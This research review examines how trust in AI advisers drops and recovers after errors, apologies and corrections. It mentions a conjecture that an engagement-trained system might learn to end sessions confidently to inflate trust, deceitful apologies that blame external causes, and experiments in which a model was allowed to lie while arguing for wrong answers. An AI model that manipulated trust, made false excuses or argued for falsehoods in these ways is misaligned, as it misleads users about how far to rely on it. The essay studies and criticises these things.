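In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The algorithm performed well overall but made incidental errors either early or late in the series. Participants' reported trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Recovery from an error in the second half of the series took at most six cases, because no more than that remained.

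The difference in reliance is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one of two similar drops can be statistically significant while the other is not. The two drops need to be compared directly. Still, Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors reduce trust less and that trust recovers faster after them. In their interpretation, people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), also found that people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, but Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

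*When Algorithms Err* (2023) found a larger difference in two experiments on a predictive algorithm. A substantial error soon after people started using the algorithm reduced their reliance on it considerably and persistently, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. But when people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error had no significant effect. One possible reason is that they could give a prediction a little less weight instead of having to either accept or abandon it.

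Trust can recover slowly. Bets stayed low for the rest of the sixty-round game, and in a trivia experiment by PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, trust recovered far more slowly than ratings of the answers' reliability did.

### One wrong label among fourteen images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found the opposite pattern for severe errors. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's label, said whether they agreed and then saw the correct label. The AI made either no errors or one, on the first image, the last image or a random one in between.

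All the errors were false alarms, in which the AI flagged something harmless. The researchers chose severe and mild errors using ratings of candidate images from 117 other people. In the paper's example of a mild error, the participant also reads in the feedback that the misclassification is "very minor". Some of the effect of severity may therefore come from telling people how to regard the error.

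Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, using 12 statements. The averages below are on a five-point scale and combine the military and social media groups.

| When the error came | Severe error | Mild error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random image | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| Never | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Neither group in the bottom row saw an error, so the difference between them gives a sense of how much the averages vary by chance. By the end, a single mild error made no visible difference to trust, wherever it came in the series. A severe error lowered trust most when it came last. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

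The evidence that a severe error lowers trust more at the end of a series than at the start is fairly weak. If the groups were of equal size, the gap of 0.26 points is only about twice its standard error. The paper lists several significant differences between the military group that saw a severe error last and other military groups, but none between that group and the one that saw a severe error first.

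Freel and colleagues found significant differences only in the military setting and conclude that people on the social media task were more forgiving, but their figures don't establish this. Compared with seeing no error, a severe error on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting. The social media difference has a *p*-value of 0.34 after a strict correction that multiplies each *p*-value by 120, the number of comparisons among the 16 groups. Before the correction, the *p*-value was about 0.003. The combined effect of timing and severity also did not differ significantly between the two settings (*p* = 0.58).

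### Goodwill and the latest impression

Recent events affect a final rating more than earlier ones do, even if people have no bias in how they remember them. Participants who saw an error on the first image saw 13 correct labels before rating the AI, while those who saw it on the last image went straight to the questionnaire. The early group's rating therefore reflects the initial loss of trust minus any recovery, and the late group's rating reflects only the loss.

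Suppose an early error lowers trust by 10 points and a late one by 6, and each later correct answer restores a fifth of the remaining loss. After 13 correct answers, the early error's effect has shrunk to about half a point. A final questionnaire would then show an effect about ten times as large for the late error, although the early one lowered trust more at the time. Some participants described this kind of recovery. One who saw an error on the first image of the social media task wrote that the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

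People may also give extra weight to their latest impression, which psychologists call a recency effect. Freel and colleagues consider this the likely reason for their result. Kahr's experiment suggests a rival explanation, that a system builds up a reserve of goodwill by performing well.

These explanations make predictions about different measures. If people build up goodwill, trust and reliance should drop less right after a late error than right after an early one. If the latest impression dominates, a trust rating at the end of the series should be lower when the error came last. Neither result rules out the other explanation.

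The belief-updating formula that Biswas and colleagues used counts every outcome equally, so a long record of right answers reduces the effect of a later error. If a user's belief instead moves a constant fraction of the way towards each new outcome, recent answers count more than older ones. The hypothetical example below starts with a 70% belief that the AI will be right and assumes 13 right answers and one error. The counting formula gives the starting belief the weight of ten observations.

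| How the user learns | Drop after an error on the first answer | Drop after an error on the last answer | Final belief, error first | Final belief, error last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every outcome equally | 6 points | 4 points | 83% | 83% |
| Moves 10% of the way each time | 7 points | 9 points | 91% | 83% |
| Moves 20% at first, shrinking steadily to 10% | 14 points | 10 points | 94% | 87% |

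The user in the last row reacts less strongly to a late error, as Kahr's experiment suggests, but ends with lower trust when the error comes last, as Freel's suggests. The two experiments may therefore conflict only because they measured trust at different times.

But none of these rules explains why recovery should be quicker after a late error. Under the counting formula, the user needs three right answers to return to their earlier belief after an error on the first answer, and seven after an error on the last. The late error lowers their belief less, but they have a higher level to return to, and each right answer raises their belief by less. Kahr and colleagues may have seen quicker recovery because a small drop soon becomes too small to detect.

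A student experiment by Mesters (2025), reported in a Berlin University Alliance conference abstract, measured trust ratings and reliance on an AI in a simulated chemical plant. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the timing made no significant difference to how closely they followed its recommendations. The abstract suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, though the difference in ratings implies that some did.

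### When many errors cluster at one end

A larger experiment found no recency effect on trust ratings. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI had drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The AI was right on 60% of the images in every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

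At the end, ratings of accuracy and trust averaged 3.06 out of 7 when most errors came early (the improving group), 3.13 when most came late (the declining group) and 3.11 when they were spread evenly. If a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy again started at 70% and moved 10% of the way towards each new outcome, it would have ended at about 76% in the improving group and 45% in the declining group. With nearly 120 people in each group, the experiment should have detected a much smaller difference than that.

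The timing of errors did have a small effect on behaviour. When the AI put its box in the wrong place on a difficult image, the participant's final box overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average if most errors had come early, and by 24% in the other two groups. The groups hardly differed on easy images. Pesenti and colleagues read this as a slight primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than later information. This agrees with the finding that early errors reduce reliance more, but only for the difficult images, where people couldn't easily see the answer for themselves.

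Pesenti's results may differ from Freel's because Freel's late group saw only one error, on the last image before the questionnaire, while Pesenti's participants saw 16, none of which stood out as much. Pesenti's participants also had to notice the errors themselves, whereas Freel's saw the correct label each time. The contrast suggests that a memorable final error can lower a rating even if people don't generally give more weight to the second half of a session.

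In a second experiment with 354 people, Pesenti and colleagues split the task into two sessions. In the first, the AI was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the AI was supposedly updated, and in the second session every group saw the same 60% accurate AI. By the end, the three groups agreed with it about equally (63%, 62% and 61% overlap) and gave it similar ratings. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. But every group got the same announcement, and participants might have adjusted just as well without it over the 40 new images.

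### Trust measured against expectations

The effect of an error depends on what the user expected as well as on the order of events. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, studied this in a task where people tried to spot deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). Some participants saw an AI's advice while making their decision, and others saw it after an initial judgment. The advice improved their performance regardless of when they saw it.

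Cooper and colleagues then modelled how participants' trust changed during the task. They found that trust affected how willing people were to agree with the AI, and that people adjusted that trust according to how capable they expected the AI to be. The experiment did not compare early with late errors, but its model is relevant to that comparison. If trust depends on expectations, the same error can affect someone who expected the AI to be nearly perfect differently from someone who expected it to be mediocre.

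Surprise alone would make late errors reduce trust more than early ones, because a user who has just seen 13 right answers expects another. For goodwill from earlier answers to limit the loss, people must also give each new outcome less weight as they gain experience. In the first row of the learning example, the late error is more surprising than the early one but reduces trust less, because it follows a longer record.

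In the data analysed by Biswas and colleagues, people changed their ratings more often after surprising outcomes and somewhat less often later in a task. When a rating changed, the gap between outcome and belief predicted the direction and size of the change.

People's expectations of an AI also vary from question to question. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought an AI was less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks than after it made errors on hard ones. A fair test of timing therefore needs early and late errors on equally difficult questions. Otherwise, an early error might reduce trust more only because it occurred on an easier question.

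### Timing when the AI shows its confidence

None of these experiments compared confident errors with hesitant ones. Freel's participants saw a plain label, such as "Cruise Ship", and Pesenti's saw a box, both without a confidence cue. The other experiments varied only when errors occurred or how people received and used the advice.

A plain label may still have seemed confident, as the plain statements in Zhou and colleagues' tests apparently did. The results on timing may therefore apply roughly to an assistant that always sounds confident. They apply less well to one whose confidence varies, because its users can respond to an error by distrusting only its confident answers.

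The expectation-based account suggests that the difference between confident and hesitant errors should grow with experience. At the start, people with the beliefs implied by Li and Steyvers's results for the overconfident AI would find an error at 90% confidence about 1.2 times as surprising as one at 60%. After 50 rounds of feedback, they would find it about three times as surprising.

If so, an assistant with a good track record should lose little trust when it makes a late error in a hedged answer, since experienced users already expect many hedged answers to be wrong. A late confident error may reduce trust much more, because it contradicts what those users have learned about the confidence cue. This prediction is drawn from separate experiments and applies only to users who get enough feedback to learn what the cue means.

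Freel and colleagues suggest that a system could increase users' trust by ending a session with correct or very confident answers, even if its earlier ones were flawed, and that a system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do this without anyone intending it. They did not test the idea. Pesenti's results give some reason to doubt that better answers at the end are enough, since the AI that improved from 40% to 80% accuracy earned no higher ratings than the one that got worse.

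An experiment to test how timing and confidence combine would need five groups. Four would see an error, either early or late and at either high or low confidence, and the fifth would see no error. Participants could rate their trust as a whole number from 0 to 10 after feedback on every problem, as in *Adjust for Trust*. The late errors should come several problems before the end, so that the experiment can measure any recovery in trust as well as the initial loss.

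## One wrong answer from a language model and attempts to repair trust

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a PNNL study, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 general trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall, so the researchers could track recovery from a single error.

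Trust dropped immediately after the error. It recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and lagged far behind the model's reliability. In their comments, participants expressed lasting distrust even though the model's later answers were accurate.

### Why trust lagged behind reliability

A reliability rating applies to a single answer, while a trust rating applies to the model and should reflect everything the user has seen it do, including the error. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can rate that answer as fully reliable right after seeing the model get another question wrong. Reliability ratings may therefore have recovered just because the fourth answer was better than the third. Trust would recover more slowly even if the user judged both the answers and the model perfectly.

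Perceived reliability still predicted differences in overall trust. Martell and colleagues take this as a sign that participants evaluated the answers critically and used their judgments to decide how far to trust the model. Some of the link could also come from people who rate everything generously.

### What a logarithmic recovery implies

On a logarithmic curve, trust after *n* right answers is

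*a* + *b* × ln(*n*),

so every doubling of *n* adds the same amount. Going from one right answer to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Seventeen answers followed the error, and on such a curve nearly half of the gain over those answers comes by the fourth and nearly three quarters by the eighth.

Forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the recovery curve. If half of the lost trust had returned by the 17th answer, the logarithmic curve would put full recovery at the 289th (17 squared). With the same halfway point, a curve on which each right answer removes a constant fraction of the remaining loss would put recovery at 94% by the 68th answer, compared with about 75% on the logarithmic curve. The two curves can look similar over 17 rounds of noisy ratings. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but a single session of 20 answers can't show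 that.

Slow recovery isn't necessarily an overreaction either. By the counting formula that Biswas and colleagues used, a user who believed before the error that the model was right with probability *q* needs

*q* / (1 − *q*)

right answers to get back to that belief, however much experience it rested on. That is four right answers for someone who started at 80%, nine for someone at 90% and 19 for someone at 95%. People who expected a language model to be nearly perfect at trivia would therefore have needed more right answers than the experiment contained.

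### Three strategies with no detectable difference

Each participant also got one of three things meant to limit the loss of trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered similarly over time in all three groups.

Because no group saw the error without an attempt at repair, this result doesn't show whether the three strategies helped equally or not at all.

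The groups were also small, at about 23 people each if they were equal in size. With groups that size, a simple comparison of two strategies has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations. That would be about 1.7 points on a ten-point scale if people's recovery had a standard deviation of about 2 points. A difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is still substantial, would go undetected about half the time. The result does make it unlikely that one strategy was dramatically better than the others. To show that the strategies were practically the same, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit.

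Participants had especially little chance to learn whether the confidence scores were useful. They saw one error, whereas people in the dot task learned to interpret an AI's scores from about 25 errors in 50 rounds. The effect of that one error probably depended on the score shown with it. A low score on the wrong third answer would have shown participants that the scores were informative, while a high score would have given them a reason to distrust the scores as well as the answers.

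### Financial advice over three rounds

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about explanations. In their first experiment, 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds read identical advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI slightly more (4.79 versus 4.44 on a seven-point scale).

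The second experiment followed 294 such people over three rounds of hypothetical advice. In round 2, about two thirds learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of those people then read a short explanation. It gave causes of the loss, such as a decline in biotech shares and global interest rates, and described the system's limits and how to treat later recommendations. The averages below combine human and AI advisers.

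| What participants saw | People | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 100 | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| An error in round 2, then an explanation | 97 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| An error in round 2, no explanation | 97 | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko conclude that the explanation helped trust recover. In a conference abstract, apparently on the same experiment, Han and Ko (2026) report that trust, satisfaction and intended reliance regained 79% to 92% of what they had initially lost.

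The final ratings are much weaker evidence that the explanation helped. In the published peer-review record for Han and Ko's paper, one reviewer called the apparently full recovery surprising, because earlier studies typically found incomplete repair, and said the explanation might not matter in round 3. Trust rose by 0.25 points from the first round to the last with an explanation and by 0.18 without one, and the difference of 0.07 is little more than half its standard error.

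Both groups that saw the error ended with more trust than they started with, but so did the group that saw no error, whose trust rose by 0.28 points. Using a statistical model, Han and Ko estimate that the error immediately lowered trust by about 0.95 points. If both groups lost that much relative to the error-free group, the group that received an explanation regained about 97% of the loss, and the group that didn't regained about 89%. Nearly all the recovery would then have happened without an explanation, perhaps because participants had seen another round of sound advice.

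Han and Ko found a strong statistical difference in how the two groups' trust changed over the three rounds. Since the groups started and finished almost level, that difference must come mostly from round 2. According to the paper, participants rated their trust in that round before reading the explanation. If so, the explanation can't have caused the gap. If they rated it afterwards, the explanation made the drop in trust smaller but had little effect on its final level.

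The quick recovery is also surprising given the slow one in the trivia experiment. One reason could be that investors who know a fund can lose money even after sensible advice blame the adviser less for a loss than they would for a wrong trivia answer. Han and Ko found that people with more financial knowledge reacted more strongly to the feedback, with trust dropping more sharply after the error and recovering more.

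Han and Ko describe trust in AI as especially sensitive to errors, but in the experiment the error's effect on trust did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers.

### An explanation that took time to work

Unlike the other two experiments, a small robot experiment had frequent ratings and a group that got almost no explanation. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined a call for help halfway through. The robot told half of them "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

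| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| A reason for the refusal | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who got it regained 98% of the trust they had lost, compared with 51% for the others. Measuring trust only once, straight after the refusal, would have shown almost no effect from the explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to the rejection and weigh the reason later.

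A longer questionnaire gave a less clear result. Between the start and end of the session, trust fell by 6.4 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.8 in the other, on a 100-point scale. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two were nearly the same size. Each group had only 19 people, and the robot hadn't got anything wrong. Its explanation showed that the refusal was justified, which a language model can't usually do for a false answer.

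### Apologies and what they blame

An apology often gives a cause for the error, and that cause affects what users expect next. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two experiments in which an AI or a human expert gave accurate estimates, then made a large error. Some participants got no apology, and some got one without an explanation. Others got an apology that admitted a limitation, such as that the tool did not yet support certain features in the image, or one that blamed something external, such as that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images.

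The weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert, according to this second-hand account. An apology alone from the AI did not significantly repair reliance on its advice or confidence in it. When the task was to estimate a weight, blaming an external cause restored reliance on the AI better than admitting a limitation. The type of explanation made no such difference when the task was to score attractiveness, which has no correct answer.

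The researchers think this happens because people see an AI's ability as fixed. If so, people would take an admitted limitation as a sign of more errors to come, even when the apology hints at future improvements. An error blamed on missing images would seem more like bad luck.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, but it measured people's opinions of AI agents, not their reliance on them. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), 37 people judged agents that varied in how sincerely they apologised and whom they blamed. They rated agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. People can admire an agent for admitting fault and still decide to rely on their own judgment.

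Studies also differ in what they count as an "internal" or "external" apology. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) reports mixed findings on whether machines should take responsibility, and gives the use of inaccurate data as an example of an AI doing so. In the weight-estimation task, however, gaps in the data counted as an external cause. Two experiments could therefore use almost the same sentence and report opposite conclusions about accepting blame, so results on the two kinds of apology are hard to compare without the exact wording.

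In *Who's Sorry Now*, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Participants generally preferred the explanatory ones but had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up. Invented facts are often stated confidently, so this result makes it harder to choose an apology that might repair trust after a confident error. Perhaps no explanation of an invented fact is very reassuring.

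### When the chatbot corrects itself

An assistant can also find its own error before the user does. In Sen and Lee's (2026) *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew itself, a webpage or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

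All three corrections reduced the false belief by similar amounts, from 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. Opinions of Drew varied more across the corrections.

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

These differences are about 0.6 standard deviations. Sen and Lee found three themes in participants' comments: the correction was honest, the error was a good-faith mistake, and Drew would keep learning. By contrast, one person in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

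Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but they measured credibility only at the end. Without a rating from before the error, or a group that saw no error, they can show that Drew was rated more credible after correcting itself than after an outside correction, but not that its credibility was undamaged. The self-correction group also rated Drew soon after it had reasoned through the evidence, while the other participants had just read a webpage or talked to Dr. Kerry. The reported statistics imply that the comparison included 102 of the 120 people.

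Participants who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their belief more after Drew's correction (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. Sen and Lee suggest that a relationship with a chatbot makes people engage with a correction, but only if it comes from that chatbot.

Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, made the comparison that Martell's experiment lacked. People built LEGO cars with help from an assistant based on a language model. Their trust was significantly higher when the assistant told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and early repair tended to work better. Someone whose car won't fit together will find out about a bad instruction anyway, so the assistant loses little by admitting it. A user given a false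 claim about spinach may learn of the error only if the assistant admits it. Self-correction could then lower trust compared with silence, but Sen and Lee could not test this because they had no group in which the error went uncorrected.

### Restoring trust that the assistant deserves

Most of these experiments count higher trust as success. That is reasonable in the trivia task, where the model made one planted error and was accurate afterwards, so a participant who stayed suspicious was too cautious. It would be a poor standard for an assistant that still gets one answer in five wrong. If a user believed 95% of its answers before an error and 80% afterwards, their trust now matches its accuracy, and an apology that brings them back to 95% makes them trust it too much again.

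The problem is clearest with the external excuse in the weight-estimation task. If the AI really lacked similar images, users have good reason to be careful with unusual pictures, but if the error had another cause, the excuse restores their reliance by misleading them. OwnYourAI reports that the researchers thought such deceitful apologies might be acceptable in some settings, such as when a navigation aid needs to keep its user calm. But a driver who is calmed by a false excuse will also be more likely to follow the next wrong direction.

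Researchers need to include some wrong answers after a repair to find out whether it restores accurate trust. A useful explanation should widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and wrong ones. For example, an assistant that has just got a date wrong might say that it often confuses dates, and its users should then check dates while continuing to accept its other answers. Their overall trust might not rise. Giving dates lower confidence scores from then on could have the same effect.

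Self-correction can justify more trust because it can remove errors. If a chatbot makes 100 statements, 20 of them false, and later corrects half of the false ones, 10 of the 90 uncorrected statements are false, or 11% instead of 20%. Users who see it catch a mistake therefore have some reason to believe what it hasn't corrected. But how much reason they have depends on how well the chatbot can catch other mistakes, and the researchers had scripted Drew's correction. So the people who found Drew more trustworthy had no better grounds for believing its other claims than the people who read the webpage.

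## Repeated conversations with and without the right answer revealed

In most of the experiments described so far, people soon found out whether the AI had been right. Jones and colleagues also tested people who didn't find out. Across four experiments, most participants discussed five questions each with a language model, and only some groups saw the correct answers. People who saw the answers came to rely much less on a model that was always wrong, while those who didn't relied on it about as much as on a model that was always right.

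### Four conversations and a test

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and said how confident they were in each answer. Most were puzzles about physics, probability or logic, such as whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). Average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, no better than guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with the model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" model did so twice and an "unhelpful" model never did. These conversations covered questions that the participant had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the model argued for the participant's answer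 twice and against it twice.

In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched. They also measured how far people's confidence moved towards the model's answer, counting a move from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other as 100 points. Someone who was 60% confident in their own answer and ended up 20% confident in the model's had moved 40 points.

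The table gives the share of participants who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Participant's first answer to the final question | Helpful model | Mixed model | Unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
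| 4 | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

### What the track record changed

The clearest contrast comes from experiment 3, in which 203 people talked with the model and were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. Jones and colleagues quote four percentages from this experiment when they summarise all their experiments, but the figures describe only its last conversation. People started that conversation with a correct answer, in which they were 95% confident on average. The 67% who followed the helpful model gave up that answer for a wrong one, after seeing the model get four out of four questions right. On average, people's confidence moved 61 points towards the helpful model's answer and 24 points towards the unhelpful model's.

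Without feedback, the share of people who switched was 10 percentage points higher for the unhelpful model than for the helpful one. With about 48 people in each group, that gap is only about one standard error, so it isn't evidence that people prefer a model with a bad record. But the result makes it unlikely that a good record gave the helpful model an advantage of more than about 10 points. With feedback, the advantage was 46 points. Experiment 2 also found no benefit from a good record without feedback, although nearly everyone switched, which left little room for one.

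The 61% in experiment 1 looks odd next to the 21% in experiment 3, because both groups had just seen the model get four questions out of four wrong. The main difference is how sure people were of their own answer to the final question. The researchers estimate the chance that someone would switch without any influence as

(1 − *c*) / 2,

where *c* is the person's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. Participants in experiment 1 had been only 21% confident in their answer to the final question, so about 40% would have switched by chance, compared with about 3% in experiment 3. The unhelpful model therefore beat chance by about 21 points in experiment 1 and 18 in experiment 3, though only the first result was statistically significant. Confidence also explains why reliance on this model seems to jump in experiment 1, from 35% in the fourth conversation to 61% in the fifth. The fourth conversation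 was about a question people had felt sure of.

A result 21 points above chance is still high for a source with that record, because anyone who expected the pattern to continue should have kept their own answer.

One reason they didn't may be that they couldn't tell why the model had been wrong. Afterwards, they rated it about as likely that the model had made errors (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A person who attributes four errors to gaps in the model's knowledge might reasonably expect it to do better on a new topic.

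Participants in the first three experiments were students at one US university, and the researchers didn't pay anyone for correct answers. People with more at stake might have learned faster.

### Reliance that starts high

In experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, when the model disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% of them ended up with its answer. After the model had given four right answers, the figure was 90%, a rise small enough to be chance. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the model only after it had proved accurate. They concluded that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

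That conclusion is a little too strong. Advisers argued for the right answer about 80% of the time in the first conversations but only half the time in the last, and right answers are easier to defend. Jones and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only first conversations in which chance decided whether the model argued for the right answer. In that comparison, reliance started at 74%, then rose by 16 points after a perfect record and fell by 19 after a mixed one. The rise was barely statistically significant, and in a broader comparison it was not significant. People may well rely more on a model that has been right, but reliance that starts at 74% has little room to rise.

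The high starting point may also be due more to the model's fluent arguments than to trust in the model. In experiment 3, another 217 people had no conversation and only saw a message saying which answer the LLM assistant considered correct. Of the people in this group who were shown the right answers afterwards, about 30% followed the first message that disagreed with them, compared with 61% to 74% in the matching conversation groups.

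The assistant's record still affected whether people followed it when it gave no reasons. With feedback, 25% followed the final message from a helpful assistant and 6% followed one from an unhelpful assistant. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may have learned whether the assistant's answers were a useful clue without forming any relationship with it.

### Human advisers arguing the same answers

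In experiment 4, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of the model. Averaged over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported what the person already thought, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the last conversation, where every adviser disagreed with the person, human advisers with a perfect record persuaded 51% of people and those with a mixed record persuaded 45%, a difference that could be chance. For the model, the difference between a perfect and a mixed record was 35 percentage points.

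The researchers described both human and AI advisers only as "an advisor". Of the people who talked with a human, 53% thought they were talking with an AI, and this belief made no clear difference to whether they switched. The result therefore doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust each other.

The human advisers also had a harder job. They were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and about half the time it wasn't the one they had chosen themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Errors like these can make an adviser's explanations sound wrong, and then even a perfect record does little to build trust.

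### What the experiments imply for hedges

Jones and colleagues didn't vary how sure the model sounded. They instructed it to be persuasive and build rapport, but gave it no instructions about expressing confidence or doubt. When they later classified the conversations, they looked for features such as flattery, mathematics and analogies, but not for hedges. The experiments therefore can't show whether the unhelpful model would have kept more trust by hedging its wrong answers, or whether people noticed any difference in tone between its true and false claims. The model's errors were also deliberate, and in the unhelpful condition it was wrong every time, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are scattered among many right answers.

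The results suggest that people need feedback to learn what an assistant's hedges mean. Suppose its plain answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged ones 50% of the time. This pattern is much subtler than always being right or always being wrong, and people without feedback failed to act on even those. A user who learns whether each answer was right would still need about 40 answers of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. An assistant that was right 80% of the time would get four answers in a row wrong only about once in 600 tries, so four straight errors are strong evidence that an assistant is less accurate than that.

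Hedges can still affect people who get no feedback. Users already know what "I'm not sure" means in ordinary conversation, and in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues it made participants follow the AI less often. But without feedback, users can't easily learn whether a particular assistant's "I'm not sure" justifies following it less often.

### Noticing that an AI is too sure of itself

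Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that few people noticed when an AI generally sounded too sure. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

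After ten practice photographs, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. In the first experiment, where they had received no feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants at the outset which kind of AI they had, showed the correct answer after each practice photograph, and gave the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. This time 76% and 74% chose correctly. The initial warning probably helped more than the feedback, since a user who sees seven right answers out of ten has little reason to doubt an average confidence of 80%. It is more surprising that about a quarter still chose wrongly after being told which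 kind of AI they had.

Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. These are the results for the overconfident AI.

| | No warning or feedback | Warning and feedback during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's predictions, out of 7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 41% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 27% | 20% |
| Gain in accuracy from seeing the AI's answers | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

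People who knew the AI was overconfident followed fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Their accuracy gain was slightly larger, though the difference could be due to chance. With a well-calibrated AI, the gain was about 12 points in both experiments.

Participants were right to discount the confidence scores, but most seem to have discounted the answers too. The warning may be partly why. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the gap for the AI in the study was 10 points.

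The underconfident AI provides better evidence of a general loss of trust. Trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, even though learning that an AI is more accurate than it sounds should make people trust its answers more. People also benefited no more from its advice than before. They may have taken the message to mean that something was wrong with the AI, without working out which way to correct for it. The two experiments used different people, but trust in the well-calibrated AI was similar in both, so the fall is unlikely to come from recruiting more suspicious people.

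In the fifty-round dot task, by contrast, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI without any explanation. People may learn how to adjust when they practice with immediate results, but learn only that they should adjust when they are given a warning.

### Where feedback comes from in ordinary use

Outside an experiment, people can judge an assistant's answers by what they already know, by what happens when they act on them, or by checking them elsewhere.

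In experiment 3, users' own knowledge gave them some protection against the model's false claims. In the first four conversations, people without feedback who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Yet the people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

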